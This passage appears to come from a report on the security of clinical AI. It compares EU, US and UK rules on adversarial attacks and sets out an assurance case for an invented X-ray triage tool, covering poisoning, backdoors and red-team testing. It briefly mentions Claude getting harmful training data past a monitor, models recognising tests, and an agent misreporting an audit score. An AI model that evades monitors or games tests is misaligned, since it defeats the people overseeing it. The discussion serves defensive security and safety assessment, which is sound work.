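Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and adversarial examples. The high-risk category includes AI medical devices that need an outside assessment under the EU's device rules, as most diagnostic software does.

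Article 15 sets no specific threshold that a system must meet. It requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, and leaves the detail largely to technical standards. It also refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's vulnerabilities. A manufacturer might argue that this part of the duty does not cover a clinic that submits images it has altered, because the clinic has permission to use the system. Regulators could reasonably reject that argument, because the separate reference to adversarial examples has no such limit.

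The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which already applies, requires manufacturers to consider information security when they develop software and to specify protections against unauthorised access, but it does not mention attacks on models. A *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved, assesses devices in all but the lowest risk class, and the manufacturer pays for the assessment. Under the AI Act, the same body would check compliance with Article 15 as part of its device assessment, so manufacturers would not need a second certificate.

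As adopted, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the start date depend on when standards are available, with a final deadline of 2 August 2028. On either timetable, Article 15 does not yet bind device manufacturers as of December 2026. Devices already on sale when the duties begin will be exempt until their makers significantly change the design.

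A second proposal, from December 2025, could have a larger effect. The Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk duties do not apply directly, and taking those duties into account when it writes more detailed device rules. Manufacturers would then have only one set of rules to follow, but protection against poisoning and evasion would depend on what the Commission included in the device rules.

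### The United Kingdom and technical standards

British device law rests on regulations from 2002 that were not written with machine learning in mind. The regulator, the MHRA, has run a trial scheme, the AI Airlock, in which it works with companies on products that are hard to assess. In October 2026, British and American officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

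Technical standards fill in some of the detail that laws leave out. The American quality rules now incorporate ISO 13485, an international standard for how device manufacturers manage quality. The FDA also points manufacturers to SW96, a standard on managing security risk, and to IEC 81001-5-1, which covers security throughout the life of health software, and it cites a technical report on security assurance cases in a footnote. These standards mostly describe good processes, so a company can follow all of them without learning how often PGD attacks succeed against its model. European standards bodies are writing standards for the AI Act, including one on cybersecurity, but they are behind schedule, and the Commission gave the delay as a reason for postponing the Act's duties.

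### The regimes compared

| Regime and status | Must the maker attack the model? | Pass mark | Who checks | Are the results public? | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B (US law, in effect since March 2023) | Not specified | None | FDA, from documents | No | Duties apply again if the change needs a new application |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance (February 2026, not binding) | Not specifically | None | Internal or outside testers; FDA reads their reports | No | Regular retesting, but less paperwork for some algorithm changes |
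| FDA guidance on AI devices (January 2025, draft) | Should address evasion and poisoning; no set attack | None | Manufacturer, then FDA | No duty to publish attack results | Monitoring plan, usually optional under 510(k) |
| FDA paper on generative AI (August 2026, for discussion) | Would include prompt injection | None proposed | Independent judges | Undecided | Possible repeat of the tests |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (adopted 2024, not yet applicable to devices) | Must protect against attacks; no set test | None | Notified body | No, but users receive some information | New assessment after a substantial change |
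| EU Medical Device Regulation (adopted 2017, in force) | Not specified | None | Notified body for most diagnostic software | No | Notified body reviews significant changes |
| UK device regulations (2002, in force) | Not specified | None | Manufacturer or an approved body, depending on risk | No | Depends on the device and the change |

The lack of a pass mark is partly a scientific problem. Most current image models would fail any reasonable threshold against an unlimited white-box attack, so a strict rule would remove nearly all of them from the market. A rule that covered only tiny changes to an image would be easier to pass, but it would not address a clinic that can swap the whole image. A regulator would first have to decide which attacker a product needs to withstand, and that may differ between a hospital triage tool and software that approves payments.

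### Tools outside device law

Many of the systems that people have the strongest financial motive to fool are not medical devices. A 2016 US law excluded administrative software, including software that processes claims and billing information, from the definition of a device. A coding tool that searches a patient's notes for the highest-paying diagnosis therefore needs no FDA authorisation. An insurer's fraud detection program generally needs none either, because it does not diagnose or treat anyone.

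The FDA also doesn't review general-purpose chatbots or many AI note-taking tools. An error in a note can still affect treatment, and attackers can target the software whatever its legal category. Covington criticises the FDA's discussion paper for not explaining which generative tools count as devices. A company therefore can't tell from the paper whether any of the proposed tests would apply to its product.

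Other laws cover parts of this gap. American privacy rules require hospitals and health insurers to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient records. These rules should discourage careless access to an archive, but they do not require anyone to test a model against adversarial inputs. Fraud law punishes a clinic that submits false images, but does not require the insurer to use software that can resist them. State rules vary, and Utah waived some of its own for Doctronic's prescription pilot.

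The EU's AI Act reaches further in some areas. Its high-risk list includes systems that set prices for health insurance, triage emergency patients or help public authorities decide who is eligible for health care. The Act as adopted applied the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026, but the November 2025 proposal would postpone them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The list does not name general health chatbots or tools that help hospitals choose billing codes, so many of those would probably fall outside Article 15.

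### Whether anyone outside can see the results

None of these regimes makes a manufacturer publish how its model performed under attack. The FDA receives detailed test reports, but the public gets only a short summary of its decision. The hospital that buys the device gets somewhat more. The FDA recommends that manufacturers give users the bill of materials, a list of network connections, instructions for secure installation and the date when security updates will end. It does not recommend giving them the penetration-test report.

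European hospitals should eventually receive more useful information, because Article 13 of the AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the developer tested and that users can expect. The Act does not prescribe a format for this statement. Hospitals could use precise statements to compare products, but they would learn almost nothing from a vague one such as "tested against industry standards".

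Manufacturers have a reasonable argument for keeping some of their security test results secret. A detailed report could show an attacker which method works, and a flaw in an installed device may take months to fix. But a manufacturer could publish the type of attack, its success rate, and the testers' level of access and independence without releasing the altered images or the code. Hospitals could then at least distinguish a product that resisted a serious attempt from one that nobody had tried to attack.

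### Regulating early or waiting

In 2019, when no one had publicly documented an attack on a clinical model in use, Finlayson and colleagues asked when to start defending against such attacks. They compared waiting to the "procrastination principle" of the early internet, whose designers left many problems for later users to solve. The argument for acting early was that hospital systems are slow to change, so weaknesses built in at the start could remain for years.

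Supporters of waiting can point out that there is still no confirmed public case of such an attack. Requiring one of the defences available at the time would probably have added cost without much protection, and adversarial training might have made products less accurate for ordinary patients. Strict controls on inputs would also have raised Slee's concern about honest workarounds.

The case for acting early has also grown stronger because there are more authorised AI devices, and some systems now take actions as well as give advice. Waiting for a confirmed attack makes sense only if someone would notice one, which is unlikely given current incident reports. Attackers might have had years of practice by the time enough cases came to light.

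American regulators have, in effect, acted early on ordinary cybersecurity and waited on attacks against models. Waiting was defensible in 2019, but waiting to require testing is harder to defend now. The main objections to early regulation concern rules that force manufacturers to adopt a particular defence. They are much weaker against a rule requiring manufacturers to have a competent tester attack the model, with full knowledge of its defences, and to report what happened. Such a rule would not become obsolete when a defence failed, because testers could change their methods.

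Skilled testers are scarce, and the expense of hiring them would be hardest on small companies. Without a pass mark, some companies would hire the least demanding tester they could find. Regulators could limit the burden by starting with products that act without a doctor's approval or whose outputs trigger payments. They could then use the first few years of results to decide whether a pass mark is realistic.

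## Building an argument that a clinical system is secure enough

A hospital deciding whether to trust a product has to weigh different kinds of evidence, such as a signature check, a report from hired attackers and a study of radiologists. Engineers in many safety-critical industries do this with an assurance case, which consists of a claim, the evidence for it, an argument that links the two, and the doubts that remain.

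For example, a company might claim that its software rejects altered X-rays. Its evidence is that a tester altered 500 files and the software rejected all of them. The argument is that every file goes through the same signature check, so 500 files are a fair test of the rest. One remaining doubt is that the tester sent all 500 through the hospital's archive, and files may be able to reach the software another way.

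### Published methods

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building safety cases for machine learning. It adopts a common definition of a safety case, under which the system has to be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A case that holds at one hospital may therefore fail at another.

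The method has six stages. In the first two, the developer works out which of the whole system's safety requirements depend on the model and turns them into measurable targets. The other four cover the data, training, testing and installation. Each stage adds to the argument, and a bad result can send the developer back to an earlier stage. In cancer screening, the targets might be rates of correct and false alarms, based on how well human experts do and how closely a clinician checks the output. Hawkins and colleagues say developers should allow for automation bias when they rely on a human check. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the whole method to a car system that brakes for pedestrians, and reports that the process produces 34 separate items of evidence.

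*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) addresses the vagueness of the phrase "acceptably safe". Its template replaces that claim with a list of requirements and adds a side argument for why a system that meets them is safe enough. In a security case, the side argument also has to show that the requirements cover every relevant attacker.

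These are safety methods, so a security case has to add a threat model. Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues (2026) advise manufacturers on this in *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies*. They work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, and they interviewed manufacturers, hospitals and security firms. They recommend analysing the AI component within the ordinary security programme, controlling data wherever it passes between organisations, and giving each part of the system only the access it needs. They also stress that manufacturers and hospitals now share responsibility with third parties such as cloud providers, which are not regulated as device makers. An assurance case should therefore state who is responsible for meeting each commitment in it.

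### A case for an invented tool

Suppose a company sells a tool that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and moves suspected cases to the top of the radiologist's queue. A hundred hospitals use it, and together they see 10,000 collapsed lungs a year. The company claims that no outsider can cause missed cases at a rate that matters.

An *outsider* here is someone with no job, login or contract at the hospital, the company or its suppliers. This definition excludes dishonest clinics, suppliers and employees, who were responsible for nearly all the frauds that prosecutors have documented. The company would need a separate security argument to cover them.

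A *missed case* is a patient with a collapsed lung whom nobody diagnoses within an hour of the X-ray. To set the *rate that matters*, Hawkins and colleagues suggest looking at existing systems, published standards and the views of experts and users. Suppose the company consults radiologists and settles on ten missed cases a year, or 0.1% of the total. An attacker could murder one chosen patient without noticeably changing that rate, so the company should also claim that no outsider can reliably choose which patient the system misses.

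The company then splits the main claim into five parts.

| Part of the claim | Evidence the company could offer |
|---|---|
| Image integrity: the model and the radiologist both receive the X-ray that the machine took | Signatures made by the X-ray machine; break-in tests at several customers' hospitals |
| Training data: no outsider has planted false labels or a backdoor | Provenance records; radiologists' re-reading of a random sample; a backdoor scan of the final model |
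| Model: no alteration that an outsider could make hides a collapsed lung | White-box attacks by testers who know every defence |
| Reader: a radiologist finds the collapsed lung in time when the tool misses it | A timed study in which the tool deliberately misses real cases |
| Recovery: the hospital notices an attack and stops it before it harms many patients | Drills with planted attacks; a stored copy of every file the model scores |

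Image integrity can have the strongest evidence, because it rests on cryptography and not on how a model behaves. The main doubt is how hospitals set up the system. As Hallajiyan and colleagues point out, one manufacturer typically assembles the whole system in cars and factories. Medical customers often connect equipment from several vendors after the sale, without much security expertise. The company can show that its software rejects unsigned files, but a hospital with an old portable X-ray machine may have switched the check off. The tool could report the share of unsigned files it accepts at each hospital, so the company could measure how often this happens.

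Random checks of the training data work fairly well, because the attacker has to plant the images before the auditor chooses which ones to inspect. If an attacker has planted 300 falsely labelled X-rays in a set of 100,000, radiologists who re-read 1,000 at random have a 95% chance of drawing at least one (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). If the attacker planted 250 in a million, the chance falls to 22%, and the radiologists would need to re-read about 12,000 to get back to 95%. They would also have to tell the planted labels from honest mistakes. If 2% of ordinary labels are wrong, a sample of 1,000 from the first example would contain about 20 honest mistakes and, on average, three planted labels.

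The claim about the model is the weakest. Undefended image models fail almost completely under white-box attack, and the defences measured on real X-rays recover only part of the lost performance. The company can't safely assume that outsiders lack the weights, because copies are on servers at 100 hospitals. It would do better to report that testers can fool the model, drop this part of the claim, and rely on keeping altered images away from the model. Passing a weak test would only make the case look stronger than it is.

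The radiologist is a real safeguard if the attacker has changed only the copy of the X-ray sent to the model. But the tool also sets the order in which the radiologist reads X-rays. If flagged X-rays wait ten minutes and the rest wait four hours, a patient whose collapsed lung was hidden from the model will still wait four hours for a diagnosis, even if the radiologist never misses a collapsed lung. A study that measured only accuracy would not reveal this delay.

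Recovery is probably the next weakest part, because a few deliberate misses look like ordinary ones. The company can improve recovery by keeping the model *locked*, so that it does not learn while in use. Chase and colleagues note that a locked model has clear versions, which its maker can check against a fixed set of test cases. A model that keeps learning from new data may change without such checks and is more exposed to poisoning. A hospital that suspects an attack can also return a locked model to its previous version.

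Multiplying the rates at each stage of an attack can give a misleading estimate of the overall risk. Suppose the integrity checks stop 99 attempts in 100, the model misreads 95% of the altered X-rays that get through, and radiologists miss 10% of the collapsed lungs the tool has not flagged. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.95 and 0.10 gives about one successful attack in 1,000 attempts.

That calculation assumes the safeguards fail independently, but they may not. An intruder who replaces the original scan in the archive with a realistic forgery can fool both the model and the radiologist. Radiologists in Mirsky's experiment found no cancer in 90% of their readings of scans with tumours removed. If radiologists missed the same share here, about one attempt in 117 would succeed. The 99-in-100 figure is also misleading, because an intruder who finds a way past the check can use it again until somebody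 closes it.

### Why random testing is not enough

Suppose the company tests the tool on 3,000 randomly chosen X-rays of collapsed lungs and it misses none, which is better than real products do. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is 0.0998%, so the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 0.1%, its limit of ten cases in 10,000. It might conclude that it has proved its claim.

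A test with no misses on 3,000 X-rays proves something only about accidental failures. The calculation assumes that future X-rays come from the same population as the 3,000 and that nobody chooses among them. Even if every one of the 3,000 could be altered to fool the model, the test would still record no misses. Finlayson's group found roughly this pattern in all three of its models. Adding random noise to the test images would not help much, because noise moves the score far less than a deliberate change of the same size.

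Statistics are still useful once testers have chosen a specific attack. If they run it on 3,000 randomly chosen X-rays and it never succeeds, they can be 95% confident that it works on fewer than 0.1% of such images. This result doesn't apply to a stronger attack, or to the same attack with larger changes to the images.

The risk implied by the 0.1% figure depends on how freely the attacker can choose among patients. Someone who wants to harm one particular patient would have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance with that attack. An extortionist who doesn't care which patients are affected could try all 10,000 cases and might succeed in as many as ten.

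### Scoring risk without a likelihood

Conventional risk scores combine how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. A manufacturer can use repair records to estimate how often a cable fails, but no such records exist for attacks on clinical models. The absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because so few would come to light. Any probability the manufacturer assigned would be close to a guess. Chase and colleagues list many threats to medical AI, but their section on AI includes no method for estimating how likely an attack is.

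One way around this is to score how easy an attack would be, as the FDA recommends for ordinary security flaws. The score is based on the access, skill, time and equipment the attacker needs. It is easier to check than a probability, because two testers can try the same attack and compare results. But it doesn't measure likelihood, and many easy attacks never happen because nobody has a reason to carry them out. The score also goes out of date, particularly if new software lets less skilled people carry out the attack.

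The company can also work backwards from its limit of ten missed cases a year. Suppose an intruder at one hospital could hide five collapsed lungs before anyone noticed. The company would stay within its limit if that happened no more than twice a year across all 100 hospitals. Now suppose a tampered update made the tool miss an extra 10% of cases at every hospital for two years. That would be 2,000 missed cases, which the company could tolerate only once in 200 years.

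The company doesn't know the true frequency of either attack, but it can use the comparison to decide where to spend its money. No record of past incidents could show that an attack happens less than once in 200 years, so the update process needs protection that does not depend on attacks being rare. An attack on a shared service can do widespread damage. Chase and colleagues cite a case in which ransomware at the cloud services of Elekta, a radiotherapy equipment maker, affected cancer treatment at more than 170 facilities.

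### Who does the testing

The manufacturer is the easiest tester to choose because it has the weights, the training data and the engineers who know how the product works. But it also has a strong interest in a good result. An independent *red team*, a group hired to attack the system, has less reason to stop early if it gets the same access and its next contract does not depend on a favourable report. Even the manufacturer may not be able to test everything. Chase and colleagues note that a company testing another firm's cloud service has to follow that firm's rules, so some parts of the system may not be tested with a realistic attack.

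AI agents could make some of this work much cheaper. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, gave agents a finished clinical model, patient data and written instructions for an audit. Each agent had to write its own code, run four tests, combine the results into a score out of 100 and file a report, all within 40 steps. The tests were:

- a one-step gradient attack
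- an attempt to work out whose records were in the training data
- a check of whether predicted probabilities matched real outcomes
- a measure of how far a patient's data had to move before the prediction changed

The six audited models predicted either breast cancer from cell measurements or death in intensive care. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 audits correctly, while the older GPT-4o completed 11. Claude's audits cost about 67 cents each and GPT-4.1's about 44 cents. Claude could audit all six models in roughly 25 minutes.

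In one failure, GPT-4o got all four test results right but added them up wrongly, reporting a score of 34.84 instead of 56.84. This is worrying for anyone who relies on such a report, because a hospital auditing a new product would not have the reference answer that let Eniolade see the mistake.

The instructions outlined each attack, so the study measured how well agents carry out attacks that have been described to them. Eniolade acknowledges that it did not cover poisoning or deep neural networks, which the X-ray tool would use. The two hardened models got perfect scores against the gradient attack, but these are hard to interpret because the models were built from decision trees, which have no gradients to follow. The attack used gradients from a simpler substitute model instead. The defence may have worked, or the substitute may have misdirected the attack. Developers had also trained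 the hardened models on the same type of attack that the audit used.

A more serious flaw is that the scoring system can pass a model that one attack reduces to guessing. Resistance to the gradient attack counts for 35% of the total, and its mark is 1 minus the fall in AUC. If the attack reduced a perfect model to guessing, the model's AUC would fall from 1 to 0.5 and it would get half marks for that test. (The paper describes this result as near zero, but its own formula gives 0.5.) With full marks on the other three tests, the model would score 82.5, and anything above 80 earns the verdict "production". Attackers go for the weakest point, so an assurance case should report the worst result instead of an average.

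Chase and colleagues favour manual red teaming because experts can explore a system's quirks in ways that automation cannot. Eniolade's results do not contradict this, since his agents did not have to invent anything. The Anthropic experiment in which Claude practised until its harmful training data passed a monitor is better evidence that agents can also search for new attacks. A sensible company would have agents repeat all the known attacks after every update, which would cost very little, and pay skilled people to look for new ones before launch. Attackers can use the same agents for the same price, so a company that rated an attack as hard because it takes expertise should reconsider that rating.

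### What carries over to other high-stakes AI

AI companies have begun to publish similar arguments about their most capable models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its conclusion about misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions, with eight numbered claims and several sub-claims, and also lists limitations. One of the eight claims is that Anthropic has considered enough threats. The X-ray company should make the same claim explicitly so that readers can challenge it.

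Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or the training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

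Medicine is similar. Attacks on X-ray models are probably rare because criminals have easier ways to make money and because a radiologist still reads the image. Neither reason depends on how well the models resist attack. Both conclusions may be correct for now, but they rely on conditions that can change even if the system stays the same. An assurance case of this kind should therefore state which changes would invalidate it. The X-ray company's case would no longer hold if hospitals let the tool clear X-rays that no radiologist had read.

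How much a reviewer can see also matters. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, much as the FDA works from a manufacturer's documents. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted parts of it, but it made no redactions. The evaluators for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had much more access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Medical regulators could do the same, so that readers can see how much they are taking on trust without attackers learning the details.

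A conclusion can also hold when one of the claims supporting it fails. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. Review can improve a case, too. After reviewing an earlier report, METR (2026) issued an updated review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

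Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of auditing AI companies. They do not make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly prove wrong, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Anthropic's numbered claims partly answer the first objection, but many use the word "unlikely", which makes them hard to refute. Claims about clinical AI are easier to refute. If a company states that testers fooled its model on 4% of X-rays with changes of up to two brightness levels, another team can repeat the test and show that the claim is wrong if the rate is actually 40%.

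The attacker also differs. In Anthropic's case the model itself may be the adversary, and the company lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. An X-ray classifier cannot recognise a test, but a backdoor in one causes much the same problem for testers, because the classifier performs well on every test that lacks the trigger.

Some features of medicine make it easier to argue that a system is secure. The X-ray tool accepts one kind of image from known machines, so it can require a signature and reject everything else, while a public chatbot has to accept whatever people type. When a hospital is slow to update the tool, test results stay valid longer because they still apply to the version in use, but known flaws also stay open longer.

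When radiologists disagree about whether a very small collapse is present, nobody can say for certain whether the tool missed it. The company could count only cases that a later CT scan confirmed, but that would leave out the borderline images that a careful attacker would prefer.

Medicine's biggest advantage is that a second reader can check the model's work. A radiologist can diagnose from the same X-ray without the model, whereas a person overseeing an AI agent that writes thousands of lines of code a day can't redo the work. But hospitals are under pressure to use these tools to save radiologists' time, and patients lose that check when no radiologist reads their X-rays.
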